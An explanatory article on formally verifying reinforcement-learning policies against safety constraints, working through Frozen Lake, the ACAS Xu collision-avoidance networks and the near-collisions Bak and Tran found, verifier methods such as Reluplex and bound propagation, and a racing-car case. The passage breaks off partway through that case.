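# Verifying reinforcement-learning policies against safety constraints, and how model uncertainty weakens the guarantees

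## What it means to verify a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards later. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. Engineers would like to use such policies in cars, aircraft and power grids, where a rare bad action can matter more than good average performance. Verifying a policy means establishing, by proof or exhaustive computation, that it meets a precise safety constraint under stated assumptions.

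### A robot on a frozen lake

Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment from a software library for reinforcement learning, is small enough to work through by hand. A robot has to cross a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and four of the squares are holes. Numbering the squares row by row from 0 gives this map:

```
start 0     1      2      3
      4    hole    6     hole
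      8     9     10     hole
    hole   13     14     goal
```

Each turn, the robot chooses left, down, right or up. The ice is slippery, so the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the edge, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Falling into a hole ends the attempt.

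This description is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard environment model in the field. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines the next state. The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, and a computer can calculate its probabilities.

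The policy "always up" keeps the robot in the top row for ever, since the edge stops it going up and the ice can only push it sideways. It never falls in, and it never arrives. The policy with the best chance of arriving looks odder. On squares 0 and 4 it steers left, into the edge, and waits for the ice to push the robot down. That brings it to square 8, and from there to square 9, without any risk. The danger starts at square 9:

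| Square | Chosen move | Where the robot may land (1/3 each) | Chance of ever falling in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | down | 13, 8, 10 | 3/17 |
| 10 | left | 9, 6, 14 | 4/17 |
| 6 | left | hole, 2, 10 | 8/17 |
| 13 | right | 14, 9, 13 | 2/17 |
| 14 | down | 14, 13, goal | 1/17 |

Each number in the last column is the average of the chances of falling into a hole from the three landing places, counting a hole as 1 and the goal as 0. Squares 2 and 8 have the same value as square 9 because the robot always returns safely from them to 9. With no time limit, the robot therefore falls into a hole with probability 3/17, about 18%, and otherwise reaches the goal. No policy can remove the risk and still reach the goal, because every route runs through square 6 or square 9, and from either one a run of bad slips can end in a hole whatever the robot chooses.

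Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, trained a neural network on this lake for 100,000 attempts and then verified it with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a formula. Their tool queries the network for its action in every state the policy can reach, and adds to the Markov chain only the states that action can lead to. Storm computed a 0.18 probability of ending in the water, so the network had in effect found the best policy. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

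### The claim and its parts

A verification result has the form "policy π in model M satisfies constraint φ". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) shortens this to π ⊨ φ. Keeping M explicit is useful because many possible failures come from the model.

The symbol π denotes one specific policy, which for a neural network means a specific value for every weight. Verification applies regardless of how those weights were produced. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes them directly from a description in ordinary language, and a model checker tests the result just as it would test a trained network. M specifies the states, the possible starting points and the probability of each transition. φ specifies what counts as harm, the period considered and the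 highest probability of harm the designer will accept. Engineers usually write φ in a temporal logic, which combines yes-or-no facts about states ("this square is a hole") with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

On the lake, the policy "always up" satisfies the constraint "never enter a hole". The policy with the best chance of arriving violates that constraint. It satisfies "enter a hole with probability at most 0.2", but would violate a limit of 0.1. A proof of "never" depends only on which moves are possible, so "always up" is safe whether the ice pushes the robot sideways half the time or a tenth of the time. A proof of "at most p" generally depends on the probabilities themselves, and a modest error in them can invalidate it.

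Whether a policy satisfies a safety constraint can also depend on the horizon, the number of steps the constraint covers. The best-arriving policy cannot reach a hole in fewer than six moves (through squares 4, 8, 9, 10 and 6), so it satisfies "never enter a hole in the first five moves". Over longer horizons, small risks add up. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure at each step has roughly a 10% chance of failing within 100 steps, and it will eventually fail if it runs without limit.

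### Proof, testing, and what a verifier can get wrong

Testing means running the policy and watching what happens. A short test could make the best-arriving policy look safe, since it gets through ten attempts without a fall about one time in seven ((14/17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). Engineers can also search deliberately for a failing run, which is called falsification. One failing run refutes a claim that a failure never happens, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that finds no failing run doesn't prove the claim.

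It is easy to check every case on sixteen squares, but a policy that takes in speeds and distances has an effectively infinite number of possible inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that handle whole sets of inputs at once. These methods check whether, for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in an acceptable set Y. This check covers a single decision, while a closed-loop check follows the policy and the environment model together over many steps.

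A verifier is sound if it never wrongly reports that a property holds. Liu and colleagues define a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when a real violation exists. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing a somewhat larger set that contains every output the network can produce. If this larger set contains no dangerous outputs, the property is proved. If it does contain some, the network may still be safe, but the verifier cannot prove it. This is usually the right tradeoff for safety, because rejecting a safe policy is less dangerous than approving an unsafe one, as an unsound verifier may do.

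A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still have bugs in its code. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Despite this penalty, eight of the thirteen entrants had results listed as wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and solved 3,164 instances. The count reached 955 for a tool that its developer calls an early implementation. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the software and hardware.

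A complete verifier can also run out of time. When one of the contest's benchmark designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers, it left 2,994 unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

### Why neural policies are hard to check

A reviewer can read a hand-written controller branch by branch, for example a rule to brake when the gap is below a set distance. A neural network's behavior comes from a large number of weights, and hardly any of them means anything alone. Its branches are hidden in its units. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Each unit therefore has two cases, and fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, around a quadrillion. Some methods rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and in the worst case the effort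 grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Gross and colleagues query the network state by state instead of analyzing its internals. This works for any architecture, but only while the states are few enough to list. In one of their tests, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. The full model had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Holding the policy fixed cut the transitions to 29 million and made the check feasible, but on a twelve-by-twelve grid it was infeasible again.

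Verification must also account for feedback, because a policy's actions determine what it observes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this breaks a common assumption in statistical learning theory, that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A thousand recorded runs of "always up" contain no information about square 10, because that policy never goes there. Changing the policy changes which squares the robot visits. A small mistake can also take a system into situations that were rare in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can therefore withstand sensor noise at every step and still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

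### Why reward and penalties are not guarantees

The lake's default reward gives 0 for a fall, the same as for standing still, which helps explain why the policy with the highest expected reward falls 18% of the time. If a designer adds a penalty of k points for falling, the policy most likely to reach the goal earns 14/17 − 3k/17 on average, leaving aside discounting and time limits. This is positive when k is below 14/3, or about 4.7, so even a fairly heavy penalty such as k = 3 leaves the best policy unchanged. Any penalty above 14/3 makes it best to stay in the top row forever.

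*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent facing a collision penalty of 100 may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or misjudges the value of an unfamiliar state. Such misjudgments matter because training only approximates the best policy. According to *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), a violation penalty does not guarantee constraint satisfaction for either the optimal policy or the learned approximation, especially outside the situations seen in training.

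A more careful approach is to separate safety from the reward. In a constrained MDP, each violation adds to a separate cost, and the policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget d. This still constrains only the average cost across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

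Their measurements suggest that this is common. They evaluated five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged at least 110 in every case. On the one task where they tried all five, the three algorithms with high reward had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded the budget even on average. A fourth met the budget with a mean of 19, but it hardly did the task, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Each figure comes from one to four training runs, so the exact numbers are rough, but the pattern is consistent.

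Some methods come with a theorem, but the guarantee covers only the quantity the theorem bounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during learning has an expected cost within budget, though an individual run can still exceed that budget.

### How a correct proof can fail to protect

Even if the verifier is sound, the program has no bugs and the proof is correct, the policy can still cause harm in three ways.

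A safety constraint may omit a harm because its formula can refer only to facts that the model includes. The lake model includes holes and a goal but not people, so a robot that ran into a person standing on square 9 would not violate any constraint.

The model may be wrong. The proof that "always up" never falls into a hole assumes that the ice never pushes the robot backward. If real ice did so once in a hundred moves, a robot on square 1 or square 3 could slide into the hole below, and with no time limit it would almost certainly end up in some hole. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) notes that even a controller's built-in certificate holds only relative to an assumed and often simplified model. Shields, components that block actions judged too risky, have the same weakness when they compute the risk from such a model. Marzari and colleagues still list model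 mismatch among the field's open problems.

The policy may also have changed since it was verified. Under continual learning, a system keeps training after deployment, so its weights soon differ from those in the proof. Changing even one decision can break the guarantee. In the lake example, if retraining makes the robot choose down instead of left on square 10, its chance of falling in rises from 3/17 to 3/8, above the verified limit of 0.2.

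A verifier cannot detect harms that the specification omits. Deciding which harms to include is part of writing the specification. The cases below mainly concern wrong models and changed policies.

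## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking single decisions and whole encounters

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near, is one of the most widely used test cases in this field. In 2017, checking one property of one of its neural networks could take days. It now takes two minutes at most, and most of the properties hold. But when two researchers checked whole encounters, they found that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a near-collision, even with perfect sensors.

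### From a table of scores to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. Its intended successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the designers of ACAS Xu modeled an encounter as a partially observable MDP, in which sensors reveal the state only approximately. They then computed a policy by dynamic programming, which works backward from the possible outcomes and scores each action in each state by the average penalty that follows.

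This process involves no trial and error because the designers supply the transition probabilities themselves, but like reinforcement learning, it produces a policy for an MDP. The objective penalizes unnecessary alerts as well as collisions, so the policy is the best average compromise between the two within the model.

The resulting table had five scores at each of 120 million grid points, according to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. Even a reduced table took up about 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, and these fit into a few megabytes.

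Two quantities determine which network runs: the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). The chosen network receives five inputs:

- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction to the intruder, as the other aircraft is known
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship, the aircraft under the system's control
- the ownship's speed
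- the intruder's speed

Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in all.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that these tests cannot rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

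### Searching for a counterexample

A toy network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how a solver closes that gap. Let x be a scaled distance between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the two units compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x).

The safe action's margin over the best alternative is m = h₂ + 2h₁ − 0.42. The network chooses the safe action whenever m is positive, so we must prove that m > 0 for every x in the range.

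A constraint solver assumes the opposite, m ≤ 0, and looks for an x that makes it true. Since x is at most 0.6, the value 1 − x is always positive, and h₂ is simply 1 − x. Only h₁ needs two cases:

- If x ≤ 0.5, then h₁ = 0 and m = 0.58 − x. A violation would need x ≥ 0.58, which contradicts x ≤ 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then h₁ = 2x − 1 and m = 3x − 1.42. A violation would need x ≤ 0.473, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

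Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. But with 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases, so a solver has to avoid checking most of them individually.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, does this by postponing the case splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that finds values satisfying a set of linear inequalities by repairing violated ones step by step. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing a mismatch in that unit five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which can determine which case other units are in without splitting them. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units was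 enough to determine the cases for all the others.

Reluplex far outperformed general-purpose solvers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, it solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, two other solvers solved two each, and another two solved none. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results are not strictly sound, although it monitored the accumulated error.

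### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved the NP-hardness mentioned earlier by showing how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a set of variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

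To build the network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The condition "B is false" then has the value 1 − B. If a clause's three conditions have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit can evaluate it:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

When all three conditions fail, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. When at least one holds, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1, however many of them hold. Adding up y for all n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Asking whether the network's output can reach n is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (A few more units keep each input close to 0 or 1, since a network's inputs can normally take values in between.)

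A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could thus quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and therefore every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained for practical tasks can be much easier to verify than networks that encode puzzles. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

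### Which properties held

The researchers wrote ten properties. Some apply to most of the networks, others to only one.

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held on 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
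| 3 and 4 | With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Both held on all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a given region | Held |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed |

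The researchers concluded that property 2 was too strict and the networks' behavior acceptable, although its violations look the worst. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts 34 networks that violate the property, where Katz and colleagues counted 35, and reports that on one network at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers violate it. The failure of property 8 was a real fault. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining, which would require new proofs.

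### Bounding the output instead

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation. They take a range of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. The simplest version treats every quantity as an interval. In the toy network, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 + 2 × 0 − 0.42 = −0.02.

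This result is inconclusive. The bound combines the smallest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.6, with the smallest h₁, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less. No single input produces both, but interval arithmetic does not keep track of that. The remedy is to divide the input range and bound each part separately:

| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on margin | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
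| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.02 | Split at 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.08 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.02 | Split at 0.55 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.03 | Proved |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.18 | Proved |

The three proved ranges cover every x from 0.4 to 0.6, so the margin is always positive. This procedure, called branch and bound, does extra work only where the bounds are too loose.

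Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in x instead of only two numbers. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least a·z, so h₁ is at least a(2x − 1). Choosing a = 1/4 gives

m ≥ (1 − x) + 2 × ¼ × (2x − 1) − 0.42 = 0.08.

The x terms cancel, and the proof needs no splits at all. The slope matters a great deal, since a = 0 gives −0.02 again and a = 1 gives −0.22. α,β-CROWN, the competition winner described earlier, searches for good slopes automatically and splits when they are not enough. With only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges, as in the table. For larger networks it usually makes more sense to split individual ReLU units into their two cases. (Similar arithmetic can bound the effect of varying the weights, which becomes useful when a policy is retrained.)

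These methods have largely solved the original ACAS Xu problems. The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. A deliberately simple tool that used optimized linear bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139.

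One of the three successful tools, Vibecheck, came second overall, with no wrong answers recorded on the main benchmarks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### What a single decision leaves out

Property 3 requires some turn when the intruder is directly ahead. A policy that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy the property at every moment and still fly almost straight into the intruder. A closed-loop check can rule out such behavior, but for ACAS Xu it must also follow the switching between networks, because each advisory helps determine which network runs a second later.

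Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ten kinds of encounter, such as a head-on approach or an intruder catching up from behind. They used forward reachability, which computes every position the aircraft could reach from a set of possible starting positions. The racing-car case below explains the method in detail. Their starting sets were small, with at most a few hundred feet of uncertainty around specific positions. Even so, when the intruder approached from behind, the calculation ran out of memory with uncertainty in both horizontal coordinates, so they had to limit it to one. The ten sets cover only a small part of the encounters the system might face.

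### Stepping backward from a near-collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to cover the full operating range. The ownship could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the networks operate. An encounter counted as a near-collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

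Their model of the flight was generous to the system:

- The sensors were perfect.
- The ownship followed each advisory exactly and at once.
- Both aircraft kept a constant speed.
- The intruder flew in a straight line.

They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which made the problem finite. Every state in a grid cell then produces the same advisory, so running the network once per cell is enough to find it. As in the frozen-lake check, there is no need to analyze the network's internals.

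They then searched backward from the near-collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into cells. With a spacing of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and with separate cells for each previous advisory and for level or changing altitude, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For one cell, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the advisory the ownship was following.
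3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set. Keep only those where a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this cell. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a near-collision.

The frozen lake illustrates why this works. Under the policy "always up", the robot moves up or sideways, so it can enter a hole only from a square below or beside the hole. Searching backward from the holes therefore never reaches the top row, where the robot starts, no matter how many steps the search takes.

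A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and exact values. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay, they halved the grid spacing in one dimension and searched again. They proved that this process eventually ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real counterexample for the original one.

### The near-collisions and the narrower proof

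With the coarsest grid, the search usually found a near-collision in under a minute, and the replay confirmed it. In one case the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away, and the aircraft passed within about 310 feet of each other. A longer detection range might fix this, although the networks would probably need retraining.

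In another case the system caused the danger. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from its path. The network advised a series of right turns that brought the ownship back into that path, and the distance between the aircraft fell to about 250 feet. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of success, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations, can hide such cases, because a system that causes some near-collisions may still prevent far more.

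A third example lasted 159 seconds and involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near-collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

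Random testing rarely finds such cases. The researchers ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, with speeds and angles drawn uniformly from the whole range. Each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions at constant altitude, but only 0.07, or roughly one per 21 million simulations, when altitude changed. None of the near-collisions in the 150 million constant-altitude runs involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. These rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic, because real encounters are not spread uniformly over speeds and angles.

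Since most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the ownship's speed. They proved the rounded system safe against every intruder in the model when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they used the original networks, they found another near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

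The proof is narrow in practice, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, far faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. Its generous assumptions also mean that it does not extend to noisy sensors, delayed responses or an intruder that changes course. The same assumptions make the near-collisions more convincing, since the system fails even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

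The proof also applies only to the rounded system, so it covers an aircraft only if the rounding step is installed. In addition, it checks the distance only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, they close 2,400 feet between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone without the analysis detecting it. Bak and Tran say standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets it uses, but they did not do this.

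Rounding also limits the method to policies with few inputs. Halving the grid spacing for all five inputs produces 32 times as many cells. With 20 inputs, it would produce about a million times as many.

### Other closed-loop checks of collision-avoidance networks

An earlier proof by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer covered a simplified system similar to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and fixed speeds for both aircraft. Their method can account for sensor errors, imprecise turns and pilot delay, but it took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, or at most a little over two processor-hours, though under more favorable assumptions.

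The 45 networks cannot be proved safe over the whole original operating range, because they do allow near-collisions within it. Researchers can still look for more conditions under which these networks are safe, or verify better networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight test problems for this purpose. The easiest varies one quantity and fixes the rest, and the hardest varies all of them. They judged the hardest to be beyond the tools available at the time, at least for the original networks without rounding.

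Their simulations also show how much depends on assuming that the intruder flies straight. With all quantities varying at constant altitude, about 8 simulations in a million ended in a near-collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 in a million when it turned at a constant rate. Some restriction on the intruder's motion is unavoidable, because a faster aircraft that keeps turning toward the ownship can always reach it. They also suggested versions with position errors of 100 feet and delays of up to a quarter of a second, but reported no results for them.

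*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes a different approach to a related system that advises climbs and descents. It uses an envelope, a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state. A separate proof shows that any controller that follows these rules avoids near-collisions indefinitely. The verifier then only has to show that the network always picks an allowed action, which is a single-decision check.

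This approach is attractive because it separates the proof about motion from the check of the network, but someone must first find a suitable envelope. According to the same paper, earlier researchers had proved networks for the vertical system correct in some special cases and incorrect in others.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Single-decision checks of small policies are now routine. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the runtimes of several tools on ACAS Xu property 1 and on policies for three simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and bringing an aircraft into formation with another). Many of the tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, bound-propagation tools outpace exact solvers as the number of queries grows. All these tests use small fully connected ReLU networks and check whether sensor noise can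 change one decision.

Some newer tools map the whole region of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely, which is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample. It is also harder. The survey includes these results, where VCAS is a vertical collision-avoidance network and coverage is the share of the unsafe region that the tool located:

| Policy | Tool | Coverage | Error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
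| VCAS | Exact method | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Spacecraft landing | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Identifying 90% of the unsafe region instead of all of it makes the VCAS calculation roughly 500 to 20,000 times faster. The speedup is well worth the lost coverage when deciding where to collect more training data. However, the partial result is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because a tenth of the unsafe inputs remain unmarked and an engineer cannot assume that an unmarked input is safe.

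Verifiers can also handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu if the range of inputs to check is small enough. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, verifiers must determine whether tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. The classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Each problem covers only a small neighborhood of one image, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the possible encounters.

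For closed-loop safety, Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks, and they name scalability as the main obstacle. The competition includes one small set of relevant problems, which use safety certificates. A certificate is a function that marks out a set of states. To prove a system safe, a verifier must show that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set. The system then stays safe forever, although the verifier checks only one step of motion. The benchmark's designers combined the policy and the environment model into a single network so that ordinary tools can check it. Three tools solved all 12 problems, confirming six certificates and refuting six. The systems have only two to six state variables.

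Policies with memory are harder still to verify. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, and its action depends on both that state and the current observation. Most verifiers unroll such a network for a fixed number of steps and vary the inputs slightly. Marzari and colleagues point out that this does not capture the uncertainty in the hidden state. A better check would cover every hidden state that some real history could produce, but nobody has an efficient way to identify those states. A verifier that uses a larger set to make sure it includes them all may report failures that could never occur.

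Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, raise two problems for verification. Their attention mechanism does not break down into linear pieces as a ReLU network does, so the bounds are looser and take more computation. They also act on histories of varying length, whereas existing methods mostly assume an input of fixed size. The two networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with billions of parameters in large language models. Because verification is so difficult, the benchmark's designers made its networks shallow and narrow and replaced one of the usual components.

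## A racing car verified in a model and driven in a real corridor

The ACAS Xu near-collisions happened in computer models of flight, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, also tested their policies on a real car. They trained a small car to steer around a corner, tried to prove twelve policies safe in a model of the corridor, and then drove all twelve in a real corridor with the same dimensions. They proved seven policies safe in the model, but one of those seven hit a wall in all ten of its runs in the unmodified corridor.

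### The car and its sensor

The F1/10 is a tenth-scale car that teams race in a competition for autonomous vehicles. In this study it drove at constant throttle around a square loop of corridors 1.5 meters wide. Ten times a second, the policy received distance readings from a laser sensor and chose a steering angle δ of up to 15 degrees to either side.

The model of the car's motion has four quantities: the position (x and y), the speed v in meters per second, and the heading θ. With the constants that the researchers measured, these quantities change at the following rates:

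```
x:   v cos θ
y:   v sin θ
v:   1.633 × (2.4 − v)
θ:   v tan(δ) / 0.45
```

The speed therefore settles at 2.4 meters per second. At that speed and full steering, the car turns about 82 degrees per second, on a circle with a radius of 1.7 meters. The radius is greater than the width of the corridor, so the car has little room to correct a turn that starts too early or too late. The model ignores sideways slip because most verification tools could not handle the function that describes it. The researchers saw no significant loss of accuracy from this omission at low speeds.

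The sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. In the model, every ray travels straight to the first wall in its path. If the wall is d meters away at its nearest point, and the ray makes an angle φ with the shortest line to the wall, the reading is d / cos φ. If the ray meets no wall within 5 meters, the reading is 5 meters.

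This formula is simple, but it causes trouble for a verifier. If a wall is 0.75 meters away, a ray pointing straight at it reads 0.75 meters, and turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about a tenth of a millimeter. A ray at 80 degrees from that direction reads 4.32 meters, and the same turn can change the reading by almost half a meter. Near a corner, a slight change in position or heading can also change which of up to four walls a ray hits.

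The researchers trained the policies in this model with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. TD3 refines DDPG by using two networks instead of one to estimate future reward, which makes training more stable. The researchers rewarded every step without a crash and penalized sharp steering, partly because smooth policies are easier to verify. With each algorithm, they trained six policies that used 21 rays, three with 64 units in each of their two hidden layers and three with 128.

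### Following every possible path at once

The safety constraint required the car to stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for 7 seconds, starting from anywhere in a 20-centimeter range in the middle of the corridor. In that time, the car makes 70 steering decisions, completes the first turn and travels about halfway along the next corridor.

Forward reachability checks this by moving a whole set of states through the model together:

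1. Start with every state the car might be in.
2. Compute every scan the sensor could produce from those states.
3. Compute every steering angle the network could choose for those scans.
4. Compute every state the car could pass through in the next tenth of a second, including the moments between decisions.
5. Check that none of them is too close to a wall, and repeat from the states at the end of the step.

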